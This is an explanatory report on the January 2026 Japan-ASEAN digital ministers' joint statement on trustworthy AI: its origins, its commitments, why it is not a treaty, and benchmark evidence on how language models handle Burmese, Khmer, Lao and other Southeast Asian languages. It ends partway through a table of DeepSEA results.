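# The January 2026 agreement between Japan and ASEAN on AI cooperation

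## What did Japan and ASEAN agree in Hanoi, and how did it come about?

On 15 January 2026, the digital ministers of Japan and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven countries, met in Hanoi and adopted a joint statement on "Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". Yoshimasa Hayashi, Japan's Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, had proposed the statement. He co-chaired the meeting with Nguyen Manh Hung, Viet Nam's Minister of Science and Technology.

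According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2026), the ministers adopted the joint statement but "welcomed" the ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026. The joint statement is a common text in which ministers from both sides, writing as "we", make sixteen numbered commitments. The Work Plan is Japan's own list of joint digital activities for the year. AI is its first item, but it also covers cybersecurity, mobile networks and contributions to regional funds.

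The Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported the next day, in *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development*, that the two sides would work together on new AI models and related laws. Jiji's longer April feature, published by Tuoi Tre News as *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026), also listed data centres and the training of people. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) includes all of this. In it, the ministers promised to cooperate on legal and regulatory frameworks "among ASEAN Member States", but the text contains no plan for a single AI law covering Japan and the region.

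The models they had in mind are mainly large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is trained on a very large collection of text. It receives a stretch of that text and predicts the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection. Once trained, the model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further on instructions and good answers, because after the first stage of training it tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

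How well a model handles a language depends heavily on how much text in that language its developers could gather. VietnamPlus, in *Japan to help Southeast Asia develop AI*, noted that AI has therefore progressed more in widely used languages such as English. Speakers of Khmer or Lao are at a disadvantage, and most of the Japanese proposals described below respond to this disadvantage.

### ASEAN and its digital ministers

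ASEAN dates from the Bangkok Declaration of 8 August 1967. Its members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. Their combined economy is about 4 trillion US dollars, and Tuoi Tre News expected it to overtake Japan's in 2027.

ASEAN's members decide by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote a reluctant government, and unlike the European Union, ASEAN has no body that passes laws for its member countries. Governments can sign treaties with one another, but much of what their ministers produce together is guidance. In February 2024, for instance, the digital ministers endorsed an ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which ASEAN (2024) presented as a practical tool for deploying AI that people can trust. In Hanoi, the ministers also took note of recommendations on AI drawn up with industry.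 ASEAN (2026) described these as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each country picks what suits its priorities and its level of technology.

ASEAN's digital ministers meet once a year. VietNamNet (2025) called their meeting ASEAN's highest mechanism for cooperation on digital technology. The ministers set the programme, and senior officials and working groups carry it out between meetings. At the January 2026 meeting, the ministers launched a digital masterplan for 2026 to 2030, approved 17 projects for the year, and welcomed regional guidelines on online scams, digital platforms and the repair of submarine cables.

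They also use the occasion to deal with outside partners. Japan, China, South Korea, India, the United States, Russia and the European Union each have a yearly digital work plan with ASEAN, as do the International Telecommunication Union and the World Bank. Several of these plans besides Japan's include AI. Japan has its own session with the ASEAN ministers, which the communications ministry describes as the only ministerial meeting where the two sides decide on cooperation in information technology. They adopted the joint statement at this session. Japan's Digital Agency reported in *Result of JAPAN-ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting in 2026* (2026) that it also sent a delegation, which presented the part of the work plan on moving data safely across borders.

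Two meetings therefore took place in Hanoi in the same week. ASEAN's own ministers' meeting ran from 15 to 16 January. Its main political text was the Hanoi Digital Declaration, which the ASEAN ministers adopted on 16 January without Japan as a party. ASEAN's *Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) has ten points, ranging from broadband and cybersecurity to energy-efficient data centres. In point 8, on AI, the ASEAN countries agree to bring their policies closer together, to work jointly on safety, led by their own Working Group on AI Governance, and to set up "sandboxes", controlled settings for trying out a technology. The declaration does not mention Japan and has only a general point on working with outside partners. Accounts of the two meetings are easy to confuse because ASEAN also recorded the adoption of the joint statement with Japan in the communiqué of its own meeting.

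Sources number the meeting with Japan differently, but "fifth" is the safer choice, since both the communications ministry and the joint statement use it. Fulcrum's *Japan-ASEAN's vision for "Co-Creating" AI*, a commentary by the regional scholars Angeline Tan and Kei Koga, calls it the sixth, which is the number of ASEAN's own meeting. The Japanese series runs one behind. The third meeting with Japan took place in Singapore in February 2024, during ASEAN's fourth (*Result of Third ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan*, 2024), and the fourth took place in Thailand in January 2025, during ASEAN's fifth (*Result of Fourth ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan*, 2025).

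Hayashi chaired a meeting during his visit to Viet Nam from 14 to 16 January. The communications ministry's *Results of Visit to the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam* (2026) reports that he also held separate talks with ministers from Viet Nam, Cambodia and Singapore, called on the Vietnamese prime minister, and asked his colleagues to back Japanese candidates for posts in two international telecommunications bodies. He signed a bilateral document on the digital economy with Chea Vandeth, Cambodia's telecommunications minister. Jiji reported that the two also agreed to cooperate on a language model for Khmer.

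### From "co-creation" to an AI initiative

The joint statement came at the end of about two years of Japanese proposals, which began broad and became steadily more specific about AI.

In December 2023 the leaders of Japan and the ASEAN countries met in Tokyo to mark fifty years of relations. They adopted ASEAN and Japan's *2023 Joint Vision Statement on ASEAN-Japan Friendship and Cooperation* (2023), which has three parts. The one on the economy is titled "Partners for Co-creation of Economy and Society of the Future". Tan and Koga trace the formal use of "co-creation" in the relationship to this document, and they read it as a change in how the two sides see each other. Japan had spoken of equality since the Fukuda Doctrine of 1977, which pledged mutual understanding with Southeast Asia and that Japan would never again become a military power. In practice, though, Japan gave and the ASEAN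 countries received. By 2023 several of those countries had grown rich enough for cooperation to run in both directions. Whether "co-creation" describes a given project depends on who supplies the money, the computers and the staff.

The leaders gave cooperation on AI only half a line in the 2023 vision, next to digitalisation. In the more concrete implementation plan they adopted the same day, they undertook to support ASEAN's work on AI governance and ethics, to explore bilateral memoranda on subjects that included AI governance, and to bring more ASEAN countries into the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body for responsible AI that Japan had helped to found.

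In February 2024, at the third ASEAN-Japan digital ministers' meeting, Japan's communications ministry recommended the results of the Hiroshima Process to the region. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, had launched this discussion of rules for advanced AI under Japan's presidency in May 2023. In a speech in Tokyo on 23 May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said that Japan would work with ASEAN to train 100,000 highly skilled people in AI and semiconductors over five years, according to a Kyodo news agency report in The Star, *Japan to work with Asean to train 100,000 digital professionals* (2024).

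Six weeks later, Kishida turned to language in a speech at the Asia Business Summit in Tokyo on 5 July. AMEICC (2024), a body for economic cooperation between Japan and ASEAN, confirms the date. The fullest description of the plan is a VietnamPlus preview of the speech, which shows what the government intended to announce but may not match Kishida's exact words. According to the preview, Japan would help Southeast Asian countries train LLMs in their own languages. Japanese developers would work with local partners to compile text and voice recordings and test the resulting models. Japan would also supply computing power, including graphics processors for training.

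Some of this was already under way. Elyza, a Tokyo company owned by the mobile carrier KDDI, was building a model for Thai. GENIAC, a Japanese support programme for AI developers, was due to hand out 29 billion yen (about 180 million dollars at the time) by the end of the fiscal year, though VietnamPlus did not say how much would go to work on Southeast Asian languages. This July 2024 plan outlined nearly everything Japan has since offered ASEAN on language models.

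In September of that year the economy ministry (METI) brought its own proposal, an "AI Innovation Roadmap", to the ASEAN economic ministers. METI's summary of the meeting, *日ASEAN経済大臣会合* (2024), records that the ministers noted the proposal with approval and looked forward to more talks on digital cooperation in Tokyo that December. This channel was separate from the one that led to Hanoi and involved different ministers on both sides.

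AI entered the digital ministers' yearly programme in January 2025. The communications ministry's *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2025* (2025) includes an entry called "AI policies", well down the list, after mobile networks and cybersecurity. In that entry, Japan proposed to cooperate on LLM research "in each language", on standards and methods for evaluating AI safety, and on matching Japanese and international guidelines with ASEAN's. Japan also wanted more ASEAN countries to join the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary group of countries that support the process.

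Tan and Koga call this plan the first explicit mention of AI in ASEAN-Japan technology cooperation, but the leaders had already included AI in both of their December 2023 documents. The claim does seem to hold for the yearly work plans, because ASEAN described the 2024 plan purely in terms of cybersecurity.

A change of prime minister and a summit turned a line in a work plan into a programme. On 26 October 2025, in Kuala Lumpur, Sanae Takaichi proposed the ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for AI to the ASEAN leaders. Jiji described it as a way to expand joint research in AI and semiconductors. But the one-page outline by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), omits semiconductors and lists research as one of eight items, two under each of four pillars. The other items cover laws, training, security, data and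 the use of AI on social problems.

### How the initiative became a joint statement

At that stage the initiative was still a Japanese proposal. According to the communications ministry's annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), Japan wanted to deepen the initiative and pursue it from then on as one shared by both sides. The result was, by the ministry's count, the first joint statement between Japan and ASEAN in the digital field.

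The statement has seven headings. Four of them correspond to the four pillars, in a different order.

| Pillar of the initiative | What Japan proposed in October 2025 | Where it is in the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Co-creation of AI solutions | A platform for solving social problems together; projects with private firms through JICA, Japan's aid agency | Heading V (paragraph 10): exchange of experience, joint AI solutions |
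| 2. Institutional development and governance | Help with AI strategies, roadmaps and laws; cooperation through the Friends Group | Heading II (paragraphs 2 to 4): safety principles, legal frameworks, matching of guidelines, the Friends Group |
| 3. Human resource development and capacity building | Training and job matching; cooperation on AI security, including cybersecurity | Heading IV (paragraphs 8 and 9): training, technology transfer, young AI developers, cybersecurity skills |
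| 4. Infrastructure support | Research on AI models for local languages and cultures; a platform for combining data | Heading III (paragraphs 5 to 7): AI models, data centres and networks, safety testing |

The statement matches the initiative closely but not exactly. A whole paragraph of the statement covers safety testing, including benchmarks and evaluation methods, but the initiative has no separate item on it. AI safety evaluation was already in the Work Plan 2025, the officials' plan from nine months before the initiative. So was the matching of guidelines, which the ministers copied into paragraph 3 almost word for word, including the odd phrase "corresponding relationship". The drafters evidently drew on both the plan and the leaders' initiative.

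The remaining headings do not correspond to any pillar. Heading I is a general commitment to strengthen the partnership and the initiative. Heading VI covers privacy, discrimination, disinformation and a fair spread of the benefits, and heading VII covers data flows, cybersecurity and economic growth. Governments have agreed on these subjects in many other places. The words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" were also in common use by then. They appear in the title of a United Nations resolution that the ministers cite, and in the title of a statement that American and ASEAN leaders adopted in October 2024, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

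The communications ministry's *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026) shows the new emphasis more clearly, moving AI from the third group of activities to the first. It keeps the previous year's entries on local-language models, safety evaluation and guidelines. Japan has added two entries directly from the initiative, one on training young AI developers in the region and one on building AI solutions jointly.

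The Hanoi joint statement does not include job matching, JICA projects or a platform for combining data, all of which Japan had presented to the ASEAN leaders in Kuala Lumpur in October. The AI section of the Work Plan 2026 does not include them either. They remain part of the initiative, which the ministers promised to strengthen in the statement's first paragraph, but the ASEAN ministers have not agreed to anything specific on these points.

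## What does the joint statement commit the ministers to, and is it binding?

The five-page joint statement that ASEAN and Japan adopted in Hanoi begins with a preamble citing documents including ASEAN's two AI guides, a United Nations resolution on AI and the Work Plan 2026. The sixteen paragraphs after the words "WE HEREBY COMMIT TO" set out the commitments. The ministers make these commitments jointly, and no paragraph gives a task to Japan alone, to a single ASEAN country or to any company.

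### Governance, models and training

Paragraph 1, under the heading "General Commitments", mostly previews the later paragraphs. The ministers commit to strengthening the Co-Creation Initiative and spreading the use of safe AI under "meaningful human oversight". They also commit to supporting discussions about each country's AI strategy and rules, but a government can do this without adopting a strategy.

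In paragraph 2, the first of three on governance, the ministers promise to make AI systems safer based on existing documents: ASEAN's two guides, its digital masterplan, the UN resolution and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. They favour a "risk-based" approach, meaning stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, and give healthcare, education, finance and public administration as examples of high-stakes sectors.

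The phrase "preparing related laws" in the Jiji Press report comes from paragraph 3. That paragraph covers only legal frameworks "among ASEAN Member States", which could mean one shared ASEAN framework or eleven national ones. The wording in the Japanese version, ASEAN and Japan's *安全、安心で信頼できるAIの推進に関する日ＡＳＥＡＮデジタル大臣共同声明* (2026), is "in each ASEAN country", which points to separate national laws. On either reading, the paragraph does not cover Japan's own laws or require any country to pass legislation.

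In the rest of paragraph 3, the ministers say they want to work out which parts of the Hiroshima Code and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business correspond to which parts of ASEAN's guides. The goal is interoperability, meaning that a company could use its compliance with one set of rules to show compliance with the other. The ministers also agree to work on AI safety through ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) and the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

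In paragraph 4, the ministers agree to explore "potential engagement" between ASEAN countries and two international groups, the Friends Group of the Hiroshima Process and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. This wording is oddly cautious for the Friends Group, since nine ASEAN countries, all but Myanmar and Timor-Leste, had already joined it by the end of December 2025, according to the Work Plan 2026 of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

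In paragraph 5, the ministers agree to cooperate "towards the development" of AI models that respect the cultures, values and languages of the ASEAN countries. This cooperation could produce a finished model, but the ministers could also claim to have kept their promise after holding only a few workshops. They specify no language, developer, owner or completion date, and Jiji added the word "new" in its summary. The second half of the paragraph, on data centres and networks, is even further from promising a result, because the ministers agree only to "promote cooperation" on building them.

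Paragraphs 6 and 7 concern safety. The ministers will "deepen" existing work with the WG-AI on testing methods and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). They will also cooperate on a training programme attached to the Safety Network.

Paragraphs 8 and 9 are under the heading on capacity building. Paragraph 8 covers training and technology transfer, and paragraph 9 covers extending existing cybersecurity courses to AI and helping young AI developers in the region. In paragraph 10, the only one under "Co-Creation of AI Solutions", the ministers encourage each other to exchange experience and agree to "co-create" AI tools for social problems, but they do not choose a problem to start with.

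### Disinformation, copyright, privacy and data flows

The six paragraphs under the last two headings cover subjects well beyond AI models. In paragraph 11 the ministers promise to cooperate so that people use AI in ways that respect "human-centred values", privacy and data governance. They set no privacy standard and leave existing national data protection laws unchanged.

Under paragraph 12, the ministers will promote transparency and the responsible use of AI, including responses to disinformation, misinformation and manipulated information. They do not say what those responses would be. They could include labelling AI-generated images, teaching people to check sources or ordering platforms to remove posts, which would affect free expression very differently. The ministers also stress the importance of protecting people from discrimination and bias.

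The same paragraph sets the condition that the ministers will do all this "while respecting intellectual property rights including copyright". This does not settle whether a developer may train a model on books and newspapers without the owners' permission, which is the most important question for paragraph 5. A team gathering text in Khmer or Lao would have to look for the answer in national law.

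In paragraph 13, the ministers "highlight" the efforts of private companies and encourage a fair spread of AI's benefits across all ASEAN countries and generations.

In paragraph 14, on moving data across borders, the ministers reaffirm "Data Free Flow with Trust", a principle that Japan has promoted internationally for years. It holds that data should move freely between countries as long as people and governments can trust what happens to it in the receiving country. But the ministers add that the flow must comply with "national laws and regulations", so a country that requires companies to keep certain data within its borders can endorse the paragraph and keep its requirement.

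At the Hanoi meeting Japan's Digital Agency described four areas of work under this principle:

- privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data together without revealing the personal details in it
- transfers of personal data between countries
- making each country's data rules easier for outsiders to see
- data governance for developing AI

The ASEAN side responded with measures of its own, including the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules and model contractual clauses. The rules are a system for certifying that companies protect personal data when they move it abroad. The clauses are ready-made terms that companies can put into contracts with foreign recipients of data. ASEAN was already working on these measures, which the communiqué of its own ministers' meeting lists as ongoing efforts of its data working groups (ASEAN, 2026). It is also preparing a guide that matches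 its contract clauses with China's, so the clauses do not tie the region to Japan's approach.

In paragraph 15, the ministers recognise that AI and economic growth depend on cybersecurity and data protection. They close the statement in paragraph 16 with a general promise to promote innovation and build a trustworthy "AI ecosystem" together.

### Strong and weak promises

The opening verbs give a first idea of how much the ministers committed to. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest by their ordinary meaning.

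| Opening verb | Paragraphs | What keeping the promise takes | Instruments the ministers name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen, deepen | 1, 2, 6 | Carrying existing work further | The Co-Creation Initiative (1); ASEAN's guides, the UN resolution and the Hiroshima Code (2); ASEAN's safety-testing programme and a comparison of guidelines (6) |
| Cooperate | 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | Working together towards an aim | A comparison of guidelines, the WG-AI and the Safety Network (3); the network's partnership programme (7); ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap and Digital Economy Framework Agreement (8); existing cybersecurity training (9); none in 5 and 11 |
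| Promote, encourage | 10, 12, 16 | Supporting an activity, often someone else's | None |
| Explore | 4 | Considering whether to act | The Friends Group and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence |
| Highlight, reaffirm, recognise | 13, 14, 15 | Holding an opinion | None, apart from the principle of Data Free Flow with Trust (14) |

Eight of the sixteen paragraphs (1 to 4 and 6 to 9) point to a particular document, body or programme, while the other eight state only an aim or an opinion. The strength of a paragraph's verb doesn't reliably show how specific the paragraph is. Paragraph 4 uses the weak verb "explore", but it concerns two existing groups, and outsiders can see whether a country joins them. There is nothing an outsider could check in paragraph 5, even though it uses the stronger verb "cooperate". Some paragraphs also contain more than their first verb suggests. Paragraph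 14, for example, opens with "reaffirm" but ends with a promise to cooperate on data governance.

The comparison of guidelines in paragraphs 3 and 6 is the easiest promise to check, because it should produce a document that anyone can read. The next easiest is the extension of cybersecurity training to AI, which can be checked by looking at whether the courses cover AI.

Much of the vaguer half of the Hanoi statement predates Japan's proposal and is modelled on the *ASEAN-U.S. Leaders' Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The two statements share a title and the phrase "WE HEREBY COMMIT TO". The Hanoi passages on digital solidarity, intellectual property, cybersecurity and the private sector are close to the 2024 text, as is most of paragraph 8. The Friends Group, the comparison of guidelines, data centres, safety testing and young AI developers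 are new. The Hanoi statement also includes a separate commitment on local languages, which the 2024 statement mentioned only in passing.

Two changes in the borrowed passages stand out. In 2024 the leaders wrote of "voluntary transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". In Hanoi the ministers wrote only "technology transfer", which sounds like a bigger promise, though they did not say which technology. The American text also contains two commitments to respect human rights in the use of AI. The matching passages in the Hanoi text use "human-centred values" and "human-centricity" instead, and the words "human rights" appear nowhere. The reason is unclear. ASEAN's leaders had accepted the phrase only fifteen months earlier, so they did not object to it in principle. "Human-centricity" is one of the principles in ASEAN's own AI guide, and the drafters may have preferred ASEAN's vocabulary.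 The Hanoi text is still looser, because treaties define human rights but not "human-centred values".

### Why the statement is not a treaty

Whether a text between governments is legally binding depends on what those governments intended. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explained how to determine their intent. He was presenting draft conclusions to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of experts on international law, as chair of its drafting committee. One looks first for an express statement in the text about whether it is binding. If there is none, one weighs the other elements together, case by case. The title "joint statement" does not determine whether the Hanoi text is binding. Fife gives the example of a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice found that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

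The ministers included no sentence on whether they meant to be legally bound. Some members of Fife's committee warned against inferring from such silence that an agreement is binding. The committee has left its list of indicators for a later session, but the usual features of a treaty are well known, and the Hanoi text lacks them:

- **Signature and ratification.** The text ends with "ADOPTED", the place and the date. There are no signatures, and no clause on ratification (a country's formal confirmation that it accepts a treaty) or on entry into force.
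- **Deadlines.** None of the sixteen paragraphs has one.
- **Money.** The ministers set no budget and name no fund.
- **Reporting.** No country has to tell the others what it has done.
- **Disputes.** There is no procedure for deciding whether someone has broken a promise.

The word "adopted" also fits a non-binding reading of the statement. Fife's committee chose "adoption" over "conclusion" when writing about non-binding agreements because "conclusion" is a term from treaty law.

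The evidence indicates that the joint statement is a political rather than legal commitment, even though it says "We hereby commit". Governments often make commitments without legal force, and the Commission's project is about such documents. The Japanese version of the joint statement uses a softer verb in the same place, "we declare". That is one side's translation, so it is weak evidence of what the ASEAN ministers intended, but a ministry that believed it had taken on legal duties would be unlikely to soften them in translation.

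No court could order a government to carry out any of the sixteen paragraphs. A government that ignores them risks some embarrassment when the ministers next meet. ASEAN has scheduled its next digital ministers' meeting and related meetings for January 2027 in Brunei. Fife noted that non-binding agreements can still help in interpreting a treaty and can have effects in a country's own law.

ASEAN does make binding digital agreements, including the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the ministers promised to promote in paragraph 8. The ASEAN countries signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that it sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, though countries will move at different speeds. *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026) describes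 it as the first legally binding region-wide agreement of its kind. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that it is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. The Hanoi statement has no such clause because it contains nothing that would enter into force.

### What the Work Plan adds

The joint statement contains no deadlines or projects, so the practical measures are left to the Work Plan 2026. The ministers recognise the plan in the statement's preamble, and the plan's AI section opens by basing its activities on the statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications drew up the plan with Japanese companies' expansion into foreign markets in mind, according to *第5回日ASEANデジタル大臣会合* (2026), part of the ministry's annual white paper.

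The plan makes some of the statement's promises more specific. Paragraph 5 of the statement refers only to "AI models", while the plan gives the example of developing large language models in national languages. The plan also includes an in-person Friends Group meeting in March 2026, the only item in its AI section with a date.

Other promises have no matching activity in the plan. It contains nothing on data centres for AI, which the ministers promised to cooperate on in paragraph 5, or on technology transfer, disinformation, copyright or discrimination. The entries in the AI section also have no budgets, but the plan gives more detail elsewhere. One entry covers the next phase of a cybersecurity training centre, which is to add training on AI security, AI development and AI governance. It gives provisional dates from June 2027 to May 2031, the groups to be trained and a line for the total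 cost, though the ministry had not yet settled the figure.

The plan also has lower standing than the statement, since only the Japanese ministry's name is on the cover and the ministers only "welcomed" it. The ministry's white paper translates "welcomed" as the Japanese word for "approved", which is slightly too strong. The ministers receive a new plan each year, which allows a light review of the previous one. In January 2026, that review consisted of one sentence in ASEAN's communiqué thanking Japan for progress on the 2025 plan.

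### The short version in the Work Plan

The Work Plan also contains a one-page version of the joint statement, with the same title and sixteen shortened points. Readers could easily mistake it for the agreement itself, but it differs from the adopted text in important ways.

| Paragraph | Full text | Short version in the Work Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safety based on ASEAN's two guides, ASEAN's masterplan, the UN resolution and the Hiroshima Code, in that order | Safety based on the Hiroshima Code "and related frameworks" |
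| 3, on laws | Frameworks "among ASEAN Member States" | "Related legal and regulatory frameworks", without saying whose |
| 3, on safety | Cooperation through the WG-AI and initiatives such as the ASEAN AI Safety Network | Cooperation "with AISI" |
| 14 | Digital solidarity and Data Free Flow with Trust, subject to national law | Digital solidarity only |

"AISI" stands for AI safety institute, a type of government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI. Japan and several other countries each have one. In the short version, it is unclear whether the term refers to Japan's institute or to such institutes in general. Neither the abbreviation nor the institutes appear in the full text.

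Someone who read only the short version could easily conclude that Japan and ASEAN will write AI laws together under a G7 code. Jiji's phrase "preparing related laws" is closer to the short version than to the full text, though this does not prove that its reporter used the short version.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications seems not to regard the differences as mistakes. Its Japanese edition, *日ASEAN デジタルワークプラン 2026* (2026), has the same wording on AISI and on the Hiroshima Code, although it keeps Data Free Flow with Trust in point 14. On 3 April the ministry (2026) issued corrections to this edition, which fixed a stray comma, a garbled phrase and a misspelt word but left the line about AISI unchanged. The white paper reprinted that line months later.

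The short version may differ from the full text because it summarises an earlier draft, from before the ASEAN side put its own guides first and replaced the safety institutes with its own bodies. Paragraph 3 of the full text does look like a patched draft, because the ministers promise to enhance interoperability and then, in the next clause, to cooperate on enhancing it. Or the ministry may have written the summary for its own purposes and kept what mattered most to Japan. Only the negotiating drafts could settle which explanation is right, so the differences do not prove that ASEAN resisted the Hiroshima Code or the institutes. ASEAN did accept the Hiroshima Code in paragraphs 2, 3 and 6 of the full text.

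The ministry's one-page version of the joint statement shows a "global" AI ecosystem linked to local ones in each country, and its white paper calls this link the core of the statement. The full text, which is the version the ministers adopted, mentions "locally rooted AI ecosystems" in paragraph 9 but contains no global ecosystem and no such link. The one-page version and the white paper are therefore better evidence of how the ministry presents the agreement than of what the ministers agreed to.

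## How well do today's AI models handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures?

After the Hanoi meeting, Yoshimasa Hayashi told reporters that many countries wanted AI that reflects their own languages and cultures, and "a foundation that avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems", according to Tuoi Tre News. Hayashi was relaying other countries' views without naming any of them, and he had just proposed closer cooperation. His account does fit what ASEAN and Japan promised in paragraph 5 of the joint statement.

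Since 2025, researchers have tested many times whether AI models handle Khmer or Burmese badly, though no test can settle how much reliance on foreign systems is too much. A model can serve a Khmer speaker poorly because it was trained on too little Khmer text, splits Khmer into too many tokens, or lacks information about Cambodian life. These problems need different remedies, and a model can have one without the others.

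### Too little text

Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much text they use in each language, so most of the evidence for a shortage of Southeast Asian text is indirect. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan et al., 2026) describes Burmese as short of data even though it has over 43 million speakers. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra et al., 2026), a Google test of 12 Southeast Asian languages, counts only Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Filipino as high-resource. Four of its five sets of test questions already existed in Thai, but none existed in Khmer or Lao, so the team had to commission translators.

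Developers in the region also have more training data for some languages than for others. AI Singapore, a research institute under the Singaporean government, adapts a family of models called SEA-LION to Southeast Asian languages. Its technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) lists the data in the main training mixture. Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese each had a set of instruction data with a weight of 10. Khmer and Lao had only texts paired with English translations, with a weight of 2, and Filipino had no data at that stage.

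A model trained on little text in a language may confuse that language with a related one. The word *lawas* can mean "week" in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, but "body" in Cebuano. Han and colleagues found that some models answered Ilocano arithmetic problems with reasoning about physical health.

Filling the gap with text written by a model may be difficult in Khmer. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers were usable when models were used to generate a large stock of good answers for a test. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the share was about 30 per cent in Khmer and 68 per cent in Japanese. For Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, it was 2 per cent and 38 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, because the questions differed between the two languages. But at 2 per cent, a developer would need a Khmer speaker to reliably pick out the one usable answer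 in every 50.

### Why Lao costs more than English

Before an LLM can process a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Designers build the tokeniser's vocabulary from character sequences that recur often in a sample of text. A common English word usually becomes a single token, while a word in a language that was rare in the sample becomes several.

The tokenisation premium is the number of tokens needed for a text in one language divided by the number needed for the same text in English. Han and colleagues compared three tokenisers and found premiums close to 1 for Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet. Burmese, Khmer and Lao had higher premiums on all three tokenisers. The highest was nearly 7, for Lao on GPT-5's tokeniser, compared with 2.3 for Lao on Gemini 3 Pro's.

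A report that comes to 10,000 tokens in English would come to almost 70,000 in Lao with GPT-5's tokeniser and 23,000 with Gemini 3 Pro's. AI companies usually charge by the token. At an illustrative price of 2 dollars per million tokens, processing a thousand such reports would cost 20 dollars in English, but in Lao it would cost 46 dollars with Gemini 3 Pro's tokeniser and almost 140 with GPT-5's. Actual prices per token differ between companies, so the model that uses fewer tokens isn't necessarily cheaper.

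The premium also reduces how much text fits in a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold twelve of these reports in English, five in Lao with a premium of 2.3, and only one in Lao with a premium of 7. Answers in Lao also take longer because the model has to produce more tokens.

Poor tokenisation also makes a language harder for a model to learn. AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.8 on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and kept Nvidia's tokeniser. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION one, so the same number of training tokens contains much less text in these languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* concludes that more data cannot fully make up for this. Replacing the tokeniser would mean changing parts of the trained model, because an LLM stores a separate set of numbers for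 each token in its vocabulary.

Even so, a model with a high premium can give good answers. GPT-5's tokeniser handles Burmese less efficiently than Google's, yet GPT-5 came third of the eight commercial models that Aung and colleagues tested in Burmese. For the strongest models, the premium mainly affects cost and speed.

### From Indonesian to Burmese

SEA-HELM (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest regular test of AI models in the region. It first covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. Native speakers help write and check the questions, which cover areas including instruction-following, conversation, reasoning, general knowledge, culture and safety. AI Singapore runs each model eight times and adjusts the scores for random guessing.

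The table gives scores from 15 September 2026 for the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model and for Nemotron 3 Super, the Nvidia model that AI Singapore built it from.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super, overall | SEA-LION v4.8, overall | Nemotron 3 Super, culture | SEA-LION v4.8, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 67.9 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 71.7 |
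| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 | 35.5 | 50.8 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 | 18.8 | 47.5 |
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 37.7 |

Nvidia's model was close to useless in Burmese. AI Singapore's extra training raised its Burmese score sixfold, but that was still about 40 points below the score for Indonesian. The results don't cover Khmer or Lao, although Loem and colleagues noted in November that the current release of SEA-HELM includes Khmer tasks. They also leave out the leading commercial models, so they show how much regional training can improve one model, but not whether a Burmese speaker would be better off with ChatGPT or Gemini.

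In DeepSEA, Han and colleagues tested both kinds of model on school mathematics, school science, reading comprehension, summarization and translation from English. Their low-resource group consists of Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Javanese, Sundanese, Cebuano and Ilocano. Each cell below gives the figures for English, the high-resource group and the low-resource group, in that order. Translation has no English figure, and a lower translation score means fewer errors.

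| Model | Mathematics, % correct | Questions about a passage | Translation errors (0–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
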